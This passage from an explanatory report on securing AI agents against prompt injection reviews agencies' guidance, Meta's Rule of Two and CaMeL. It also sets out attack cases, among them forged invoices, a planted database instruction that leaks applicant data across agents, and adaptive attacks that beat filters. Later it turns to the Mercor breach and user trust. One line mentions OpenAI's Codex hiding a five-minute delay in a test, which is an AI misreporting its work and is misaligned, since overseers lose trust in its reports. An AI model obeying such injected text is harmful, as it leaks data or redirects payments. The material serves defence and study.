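The November judgement describes past attacks, and a test published in December gives a reason for caution in applying it to future ones. The UK AI Security Institute let models attack a simulated company network that had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.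 The NCSC cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably defeat any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team, but it still advised companies to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days.

The judgement does not extend to prompt injection. In the attacks the NCSC described, attackers used AI as a tool, and the weaknesses had known remedies. David C of the same agency has warned that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy. A forged invoice also arrives through a mailbox that must accept outside messages.

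Standard security practice can still prevent much of the harm after an agent is hijacked. Granting only the permissions a task requires would have kept Cline's agent from using the command line, though this helps less with an assistant such as Copilot that needs access to private files.

### Narrowing what a hijacked agent can do

The most detailed official advice on agents is the joint guidance that six agencies from five countries published on 1 May 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend replacing permanent passwords with credentials that expire when a job ends. They also recommend giving each agent its own identity, so that a company can see which agent did what and cut off one without stopping the others. If the distributor's agent received a new database login for each invoice, and each login expired after two minutes, a thief who found one in a log probably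 couldn't use it.

An expiry time does not protect against hijacking, however, because the injected text takes effect while the login is valid. The login also has to permit only a narrow set of actions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states that a valid credential does not establish which actions someone has authorised. OpenAI sells agents to businesses, so this is a vendor's advice about its own kind of product, but the forged invoice supports it.

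A company can make it harder for a hijacked agent to send data away by blocking all outgoing connections except those to approved addresses. The list of approved addresses has to be very short, because attackers got data out of Copilot through an approved Microsoft address, and testers of GitHub's agent got data out through GitHub itself. The company also has to control DNS lookups, which carried a stolen key past a firewall in the poisoned-model experiments.

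If an agent has to run code, it should do so in an isolated environment without stored passwords or access to the company's network. Isolation contains malicious programs, but it does not stop an agent from misusing a function it is allowed to use. For example, an isolated agent with permission to send email can still leak confidential data in a plausible message (Tallam and Miller, 2025, *Operationalizing CaMeL*).

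Fixed rules outside the model cover that case. The software that carries out tool calls can block mail to any address that isn't in the supplier's record, whatever the model outputs. The joint guidance also calls for an approved list of tools and versions, logs that agents cannot alter, and a ban on agents changing their own permissions. In uncertain cases, the agent should stop and refer the matter to a person.

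The agencies have not tested these measures as a package, and their guidance mixes firm limits with weaker ones, such as filters for malicious instructions. The agencies also suggest that a company may not need an agent for repetitive work, which could be the most useful advice for someone who processes invoices. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reports that the NCSC published further interim advice on 20 August, telling organisations to isolate and monitor agents and to keep the ability to shut them down.

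### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns these limits into a test that a developer can apply to a design. The rule lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent should have at most two of these three within one session, meaning a single continuous context. If a task requires all three, a person or another reliable check has to approve what the agent does.

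The distributor's original agent has all three properties. Removing A would mean accepting email only from trusted senders, which fails if a criminal takes over a supplier's mailbox. Removing B would leave the agent unable to check anything against the supplier database. Removing C is the practical choice, because the agent could still read invoices and look up records, but a person would have to approve any change or outgoing message.

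The rule covers more than Willison's lethal trifecta because C includes changing data as well as sending it out. However, its protection depends on reading B broadly. A developer who takes B to mean only private data would still approve an agent that can overwrite payment details but not look anything up, a dangerous design that also passes Willison's test. Counting the supplier database as a sensitive system avoids this mistake.

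Meta allows an agent to switch between combinations during a session. For example, an agent can read the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Any injected text stays in the agent's context after the switch, so the block on communication has to be complete. Meta also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

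### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

The Rule of Two restricts what an agent can do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to keep more of the agent's abilities by controlling how outside text can affect them. It builds on Willison's idea of using two models, one that can use tools and one that reads untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. For the distributor, the steps would be as follows.

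1. The planning model receives the company's request and the descriptions of the tools. It sees nothing from the email. It writes a short Python program that reads the invoice, looks up the supplier, compares the bank accounts, and then either records the invoice or refers it to an employee.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When it fetches the email, it stores the text as a value without showing it to the planning model.
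3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the invoice number, the amount and the account number. A hidden passage can distort these answers.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and which other values depend on it.
5. Before every tool call, the interpreter compares this history with the company's rules. One rule could forbid sending private data to a person who may not read it. Another could stop an account number that came from an email from entering a supplier's record.

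The main guarantee is called control-flow integrity. Outside text can determine which branch of the plan the program takes, but if the interpreter works correctly, it cannot add a step that the planning model did not write. If the plan contains no instruction to change a bank account, no wording in the PDF can create one.

CaMeL's guarantee does not make the plan itself safe. If the plan is to update the account whenever an invoice lists a new one, a forged invoice will trigger the update. The company's rules have to block this, and someone has to write them correctly for every tool. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it does not help if an employee pastes an attacker's text into that request.

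Information can leak indirectly too. Tallam and Miller point out that if a program fetches a web page once for every unit of a secret number, the page's owner can find the number by counting the requests in the access log. They also warn that a summary of a malicious document may repeat the document's instructions to a human reader, who might follow them.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

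CaMeL's planning model has to write code for data it has not seen, which makes some tasks difficult or impossible. An ordinary agent can open a message, find an unexpected request and work out what to do next, but CaMeL's code has to allow for that request in advance. The planning model also needs an exact description of the format of each tool's results.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models with and without CaMeL on 112 workplace tasks in which one agent delegated work to several others. On average, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the reduction was 13.4 points. Better models seem to write better plans, but the study tested only five models and the trend was not entirely consistent on a second benchmark.

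Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, but they don't compare this with an unprotected agent, and their reference for the figure points to a different paper. They also estimate that using the second model on ten emails could take more than ten seconds. That delay would annoy a customer in a chat, but it hardly matters for invoices that the distributor pays on Friday.

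Repetitive work reduces the overhead further. Every invoice needs much the same steps, so a programmer could write and check the plan once instead of having a model write it each time. Tallam and Miller suggest reusing plans and replacing the reading model with ordinary software where the data has a fixed format. In their company's internal tests, these measures cut token use and delay by up to half.

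### Why CaMeL needs changes when agents work together

A system can be vulnerable even if every agent in it uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinator agent passed work to a database agent and a messaging agent. They asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applicants, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

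The database agent and the coordinator followed their original plans. But the coordinator put the summary, which included the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated that request as coming from its trusted user, so its own planning model read the instruction and added a step that emailed the data out.

The researchers call this "boundary laundering" and prove that it is a general problem. In any system with a tool that returns untrusted text and at least two agents that can freely pass results to one another, at least one legitimate request will let outside text influence an agent's plan.

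Their successor, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and another for data, which that model never receives. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and it tracks where data came from as it moves between agents. This lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

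In tests of 949 attacks per model on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The attacks came from a fixed collection that no longer works on some models. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any added defence, but the researchers do not take this as proof that it would resist a stronger attacker. The proof about the plan is therefore better evidence for multi-CaMeL than the 0% success rate.

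The experiments also ran without any company rules on data, so they don't show how well such rules work or how many more tasks they would block. Ilia Shumailov, who helped design CaMeL, co-wrote the paper with Peters-Gill and works for the company AI Sequrity, so the test was not independent.

Progent, the rule-checking program that Narisetty and colleagues tested, doesn't require a complete plan in advance, but it also doesn't track how outside text influenced a call. An attacker who can achieve their aim using only permitted calls can get past it.

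### How filters and trained defences fare against attackers who adapt

Many simpler defences leave the agent's design unchanged and try to make the model notice or ignore injected text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the tests that Narisetty and colleagues cite, which covered ten defences against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The developers of these defences had mostly tested them against fixed sets of attacks or weak automated attacks.

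Nasr and colleagues instead designed attacks for each defence. In their automated method, a program proposed a text, measured how close the text came to succeeding, kept the best versions and tried again. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The table shows results for eight of the defences against injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
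|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | Mark which text to trust, or repeat the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate model screens the text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model screens the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

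SecAlign had let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks, and the defences in the first row as little as 1%. Filters failed because successful injections often looked like ordinary office messages. One claimed that company policy required staff to delete a tracking file after rescheduling a meeting. A filter strict enough to block that message would also block many genuine instructions.

The test favoured the attackers in some respects. They had plenty of computing power, and the automated attack on the filters could see how confident each filter was, whereas someone emailing the distributor would see only the replies. However, the human participants had limited information and still succeeded in every scenario the researchers compared, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. The human result combined the attempts of hundreds of people, so a single criminal would probably do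 worse.

The researchers worked mainly at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the results were unfavourable to at least one employer's product, Google's Model Armor. They didn't test CaMeL, and the findings do not apply to fixed rules outside a model. The Gray Swan competition and Google DeepMind's later tests support the findings on trained defences.

Filters are still worth having because they are easy to install and they stop some careless attackers. Most of the malicious text that Google found on the web was crude. A filter also gives staff an early warning if someone starts sending injections. But a company must not give an agent more permissions just because a message passed the filter.

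False alarms limit how much attention staff can give each warning. As a hypothetical example, suppose the distributor receives 20,000 emails a year, two of which contain injections, and its filter wrongly flags 1% of legitimate emails. Staff would see about 200 false alarms and at most two real ones, so an alarm that required a long investigation each time would soon lose its value.

### Which actions deserve a person's approval

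The joint guidance recommends human approval for actions where a mistake would be harmful or hard to reverse, such as resetting a system, opening an outside network connection or deleting important records. The company's designers or operators should decide which actions qualify, because an agent could be manipulated into classifying a dangerous action as routine.

Tallam and Miller propose three levels of checks on an agent's actions. An agent could read low-risk data after a basic check. Changes within the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if they involved untrusted data, and irreversible actions such as payments would need stronger approval. They argue that fewer approval requests would reduce "prompt fatigue", in which people approve warnings without reading them.

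Tallam and Miller, like Meta, treat blind approval as a real danger, but neither source measures how often people approve an agent's harmful actions. Tallam and Miller support the point with a 2016 article on security fatigue, which predates these agents. The concern is plausible, but these sources give a company no basis for deciding how many approval requests per day are too many.

The distributor can at least limit the number of approval requests by requiring approval only when a supplier changes its bank account. If it has 200 suppliers and each changes its account once in five years, staff would face about 40 requests a year. Approving a reply to each of its 20,000 emails a year would mean about 80 requests every working day.

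Approval must also be based on information that the attacker does not control. A hijacked agent can describe a false account change as a routine correction, much as OpenAI's Codex hid a five-minute delay in NVIDIA's test. The approval screen should take the old account number directly from the database and the new one directly from the proposed change, and the employee should phone the supplier on a number already on file. The joint guidance suggests having several agents approve moderate-risk actions, but if they use the same model, one well-written injection might deceive them all.

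### The invoice agent rebuilt

The distributor can rebuild its workflow with most of these controls. It puts the builder, gateway and inference server on a private network, requires a login for each, and pins the versions of their components. One person is responsible for applying patches and revoking leaked keys.

A model without tools reads each email and PDF. It returns only an invoice number, an amount, a supplier number and a bank account, each in a fixed format. Ordinary software then follows steps written by a programmer: it looks up the supplier, compares the account with the one on file, and matches the amount to an order. If everything agrees, the software records the invoice for payment. Otherwise, it puts the invoice in a queue for an employee.

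The software's database login expires after each invoice. It can read supplier records and add invoices, but it cannot change payment details. Replies use standard wording and go only to the address on file. Only an employee can change a supplier's bank account, and only after phoning the supplier. The new account takes effect a week later.

The forged invoice now meets an obstacle at several points.

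| Step of the attack | Original agent | Rebuilt workflow |
|---|---|---|
| The forged invoice arrives | Possible | Possible |
| Hidden text influences the model that reads it | Possible | Possible, but the model can return only four values |
| The model requests a new bank account for the supplier | Possible | No such tool exists |
| The database accepts the change | Yes | The workflow's login does not allow it |
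| An employee makes the change by mistake | Unnecessary | Possible if the employee skips the phone call or calls a number from the email |
| The Friday payment goes to the attacker | Yes | Only after an employee's mistake, or a break-in elsewhere |

Some attacks remain possible. Hidden text could make the reading model output a false amount, which would get through if it happened to match another open order. An attacker could send hundreds of mismatched invoices to fill the queue and tire the employee who checks it. A new supplier has no account on file to compare against, so a convincing fake company could still enter the system if staff approved it. Someone who broke into the accounting system could change a supplier's account on file without sending an invoice.

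The distributor also loses much of the convenience it bought an agent for. The model can no longer answer a supplier's unusual question or correct a record on its own. A supplier that changes banks has to wait at least a week, and invoices with small errors go to an employee even when the right answer is obvious. Adding a new kind of task requires a programmer, rather than just a new sentence in the system prompt.

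The rebuilt workflow is hardly an agent any more under the joint guidance's definition, since the model no longer chooses any actions. This is a reasonable trade-off for invoices, because the work is repetitive and a mistake can cost a full payment. A company would lose far more by making the same changes if its staff need an assistant to search files, write to customers and handle unpredictable requests.

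## What security failures do to user trust

Suppliers to the plumbing parts distributor cannot tell whether it runs the original invoice agent or the rebuilt workflow, because they email an invoice and get a polite reply either way. Their trust therefore depends on what they have heard about the distributor, what they could lose and whether they have other customers.

Trust can mean three measurable things, which do not always change together. Surveys measure what people say they trust, permission settings show what access people give an agent and whether they later withdraw it, and sales figures show whether business customers stay. After a breach, a supplier might say it distrusts the distributor but keep emailing its bank details because it has no other way to get paid, and keep selling because the distributor buys a lot of parts.

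None of these measures shows whether the trust is deserved. A system deserves trust if it protects what people give it, which depends on its permissions, patching and monitoring. Suppliers who were happy with the original agent trusted it too much, since one forged invoice could have redirected their payments. If news of a breach at another company made them avoid the rebuilt workflow, they would be trusting it too little. A survey that recorded a drop in trust would not show whether the drop was a sensible correction or an overreaction.

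### What intruders took from Mercor

The malicious LiteLLM packages of March 2026 harmed Mercor, which recruits experts for AI training. According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected contractors, an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks online attacks, lists Mercor as the first organisation to confirm publicly that this hacking campaign had harmed it.

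The extortion group Lapsus$ said it had taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code. The group published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). It was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained this material.

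| Claim | Who made it | What Mercor has confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder took about four terabytes | Lapsus$ | A download, but not its size |
| The data included customers' datasets and details of secret projects | Unconfirmed reports online | A "very limited" effect on customer information |
| The data included identity documents and recordings of faces and voices | Press reports and lawsuits | Sensitive information about some contractors; it told each of them which kinds |
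| The breach affected more than 40,000 people | A lawsuit | "Only a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts |

The last column comes mainly from the findings that Mercor (2026) published on 25 June, after an investigation with Google's security firm Mandiant and others. The two counts of affected people do not necessarily conflict. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* describes the lawsuit that gives the figure of 40,000, which would be 0.8% of Mercor's experts. Mercor also said that the breach affected no employee data, but this covers only its few hundred full-time staff, because the experts are contractors.

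The dates in Mercor's letter show the intruder had up to a week of access, although the company says it detected the activity quickly. The malicious packages were gone within hours, so the intruder probably kept using stolen credentials.

### Which customers stayed

Meta paused all its work with Mercor in early April. Mint, citing WIRED, reported that the pause was indefinite and that other major AI laboratories were reconsidering their work with the company. OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that both were still Mercor customers in July.

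Meta's pause apparently became permanent. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta ended the relationship after a security review, but does not say where Meta announced this. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, also treats Meta as a lost customer. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with Mercor's June statement that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it. Mercor may not have counted Meta as a frontier lab, or may have counted only the labs that stayed.

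Mercor's business still grew quickly. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in July that annualised revenue had reached $2 billion, double the figure four months earlier. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that build AI models. These are gross figures, and Mercor reportedly pays contractors 60% to 70% of what it bills.

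In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of October 2025. The total includes an offer to buy employees' shares, so not all of the money went to the company (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*). The investors were betting on Mercor's future sales, so their confidence is poor evidence of what customers think of its security.

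The sales figures are better evidence, but they do not prove that customers trusted Mercor with their data. Mercor says many customers do the work on their own platforms, in which case a break-in at Mercor would expose little of their information. It also told each customer what it had found about that customer's data. OpenAI may have stayed because it knew more than the public did, or because it had little at risk. Revenue might also have grown faster without the breach.

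Meta had invested in Scale AI, one of Mercor's competitors, so it could probably replace Mercor more easily than others could. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* suggests that Meta mainly worried that rivals would learn how it trains its models. Either reason could explain the pause, even if Meta judged Mercor's security no worse than OpenAI did.

Mercor's next customers may be a better test of how security failures affect trust. The company plans to sell evaluations to ordinary businesses that want to know whether an AI agent can be trusted with a job. To build an evaluation, it needs to know how the business runs, including its internal systems and policies. Companies that have never worked with Mercor can more easily refuse to share this information than a laboratory that already depends on its experts.

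### Why contractors may stay after losing trust

Contractors sued Mercor over the breach. HR Dive found at least four class actions in one Californian federal court in April. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, counts at least seven in total by 23 April. The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Mercor disputes the claims, calling them speculative, and says it complies with the law.

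The number of lawsuits against Mercor is a poor measure of how much the breach damaged trust. In the months before the breach, contractors had already filed three class actions over the company's reliance on independent contractors. Some of the new claims concern Mercor's ordinary practices, which plaintiffs say included monitoring contractors' computers, sharing the data with clients, and using recorded interviews to train AI models. If this is true, contractors already had reason to distrust Mercor, and the breach drew attention to it.

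Contractors do not appear to have left in large numbers. Mercor counted nearly five million experts in June and more than five million in November. But the total may include people who signed up and never worked for Mercor, as well as people who quit in April.

A contractor might stay with the company without trusting it. Futurism describes many of the workers as job-seekers who could not find other employment, so they could lose their income by leaving. Leaving would also do little for their security, because it would not recover data that an intruder already has. Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* quotes the head of a company that sells deepfake detection, who warns that criminals could use the stolen material to impersonate the people it came from. He has a commercial interest in that warning, but people can replace a password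 much more easily than a face or a voice.

### How much access people give agents

Consumers face a similar choice when an agent asks for access to their accounts. TechRadar quotes figures from Menlo Ventures' report *2026: The State of Consumer AI*.

| What consumers have given agents access to | Share |
|---|---|
| Email | 36% |
| Web browser | 33% |
| Messaging apps | 31% |
| Cloud storage | 29% |
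| Calendar | 27% |
| Health apps | 23% |
| Financial accounts | 20% |

Menlo is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so it benefits from high adoption figures. TechRadar does not give the size or make-up of the 2026 sample. The previous edition, *2025: The State of Consumer AI* (Carolan, Martin and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 5,031 US adults with the polling company Morning Consult and weighted the answers by education, gender, age, race and region. A sample like that can support national estimates, but Menlo may have used a different one in 2026.

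The meaning of the 36% also depends on whom Menlo counts as consumers. If it is a share of all adults, more than a third of adults have connected an agent to their email. If it is a share of people who use agents, and they make up a hypothetical quarter of adults, only 9% of all adults have done so.

People seem more careful about connecting AI agents to their financial and health accounts than to their email, though this may partly be because some agents don't support those connections. This caution may protect them less than they expect. Many services send password-reset links by email, so an attacker who exploits an agent that can read a mailbox may be able to get into accounts the user never connected.

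The Menlo figures show that people granted access at some point, but not how many later withdrew it or whether anyone did so because of a security failure. The companies that run the mailboxes could find out from their own records by counting the users who disconnected an agent in the weeks after news of a flaw.

### What people say about shopping agents

Attitude surveys can give very different results for seemingly the same question. In January 2026, Mod7 Research Strategy surveyed 1,068 US adults and kept 881 responses after quality checks. EMARKETER's *Most genAI users reject AI ads and shopping agents alike* reports that 46% of AI assistant users resisted both advertising in the assistants and agents that shop. This was the largest group, since fewer people were open to either, but it was not the majority that "most" in the title implies.

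PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping* gives a much more favourable result than the finding that 46% resist shopping agents. The two figures cannot both be right for the same people and the same question, because if 46% resist the agents, at most 54% can accept them.

The wording probably explains much of the gap between the surveys. PYMNTS also found that consumers set firm limits on what an agent can do with their money on its own. Someone who would let an agent compare prices but not pay could count as a yes in one survey and a no in the other. The distributor would have the same problem if it asked suppliers whether they "trust AI", because they might accept a model that reads their invoices but object to one that can change their bank details.

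People may resist shopping agents for reasons unrelated to security, such as disliking advertising, enjoying choosing things themselves or expecting the agent to favour whoever pays its maker. To connect trust with security failures, researchers would have to ask comparable samples the same survey question before and after a widely reported failure, and ask whether people had heard of it.

### Whether breaches make users withdraw

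One view is that users learn about a risk from a breach and respond by leaving. Meta's decision to suspend its contract within days of the disclosure supports this view, though Meta also had staff who could investigate and secrets worth protecting. Some contractors were angry enough to sue, but a contractor can sue a company and still work for it.

The other view is that people keep delegating because they cannot see the risk or have no alternative. Mercor's growth and the Menlo figures are consistent with this, but also with people understanding the risk and accepting it. An employee who connects an agent to a mailbox may save an hour a day and reasonably consider that worth a small chance of a leak.

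Customers seem most likely to withdraw when they learn of a failure, have something valuable at stake and can replace the supplier cheaply. Meta probably met all three conditions. A contractor who needed the work met only the first two, and a consumer whose email assistant has an unpublished flaw does not meet the first. This is more a hypothesis than a finding, because it rests on one well-reported breach and a few surveys.

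It is also uncertain whether the same pattern would follow a prompt injection. Mercor's intruder got in through a poisoned software package, which most contractors had probably never heard of. In an injection, users may see their own assistant forward a private file, for example, which could damage their trust in it more directly. But the victim is not always the agent's user. A supplier whose payment went to a thief would probably blame the distributor, without knowing or caring that a model had changed the account number.

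### What users have no way of knowing

Users can't judge a service unless they know which companies handle their data. People who had signed up only for Notion could hardly have assessed the security of Fireworks, the hosting company it used. According to Futurism, Mercor did not tell its contractors whose AI they were training, which would have made it hard for them to learn who else held their work.

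Even Mercor's letter to the victims is confusing about the supply chain. It describes LiteLLM as a "code scanning tool", which fits Trivy instead. A contractor who used the letter to check whether another employer ran the same software could easily have looked for the wrong tool.

Mercor emailed contractors about the incident in early April but did not tell individuals that the intruder had taken their data until 25 and 26 June, almost three months after the intrusion ended. Mercor says it needed the time to be accurate, which is plausible for such a large set of files. Until then, contractors had to decide whether to keep working there and whether to freeze their credit records without knowing if they were affected.

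When a vendor repairs a flaw without announcing it, users have nothing to react to, so their steady trust is no evidence of how secure the vendor is. Users can also judge a company too harshly because it disclosed an attack. Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack, but according to SANS it was the first to come forward. Anyone choosing suppliers by their headlines would have marked down Mercor and kept a supplier that was also hit but stayed silent, even if that supplier had lost more.

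This gives companies a reason to say as little as the law allows. Customers can reduce the problem by asking every supplier the same questions, whether or not that supplier has been in the news. The distributor's suppliers could ask which outside companies process their invoices, whether any software can change a bank account without a person's approval, and how soon they would hear about a breach. The answers would help them more than a general assurance about security.

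Mercor has published a list of improvements, including an audit of outside software, regular replacement of credentials, round-the-clock monitoring and tests by independent researchers. These measures address the way the intruder got in. Outsiders cannot check how well Mercor carries them out, so a customer who returns because of the list still relies on Mercor's word.

### How an experiment could separate the explanations

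A controlled experiment could test whether people withdraw after a failure and what brings them back. Volunteers would use an email assistant for a week and choose what it may access. The researchers would then assign them at random to one of five groups:

- nothing goes wrong;
- an injected email makes the assistant forward a private message, and the user sees this;
- the same failure, followed by an apology;
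- the same failure, followed by an explanation of the cause;
- the same failure, followed by an explanation and a new rule that the assistant must ask before it sends anything.

The researchers would record users' stated trust and actual permissions straight afterwards and again a month later. The second check matters because people may switch off access in alarm, then restore it when they miss the convenience.

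Detecting a small effect would require a large study. Suppose 36% of people normally connect their email, as in the Menlo survey, and the failure cuts this to 30%. Each group would need about 960 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the failure halved the share to 18%, about 90 people per group would be enough.

Two additions would make the results more useful. The researchers could give half of the people in each group access to a second assistant. If many more of those people stopped using the first one, it would suggest that the others had stayed for lack of an alternative. The researchers could also make the new rule work for some people and only appear to work for others. If both sets of people restored their permissions equally often, the repair would have won back trust whether or not the rule worked.

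The experiment would have to use invented messages, because researchers should not leak real ones. Participants who lose nothing themselves may forgive an assistant more easily than Mercor's contractors would forgive the loss of their identity documents, so the study would probably understate how many users leave after a serious breach.
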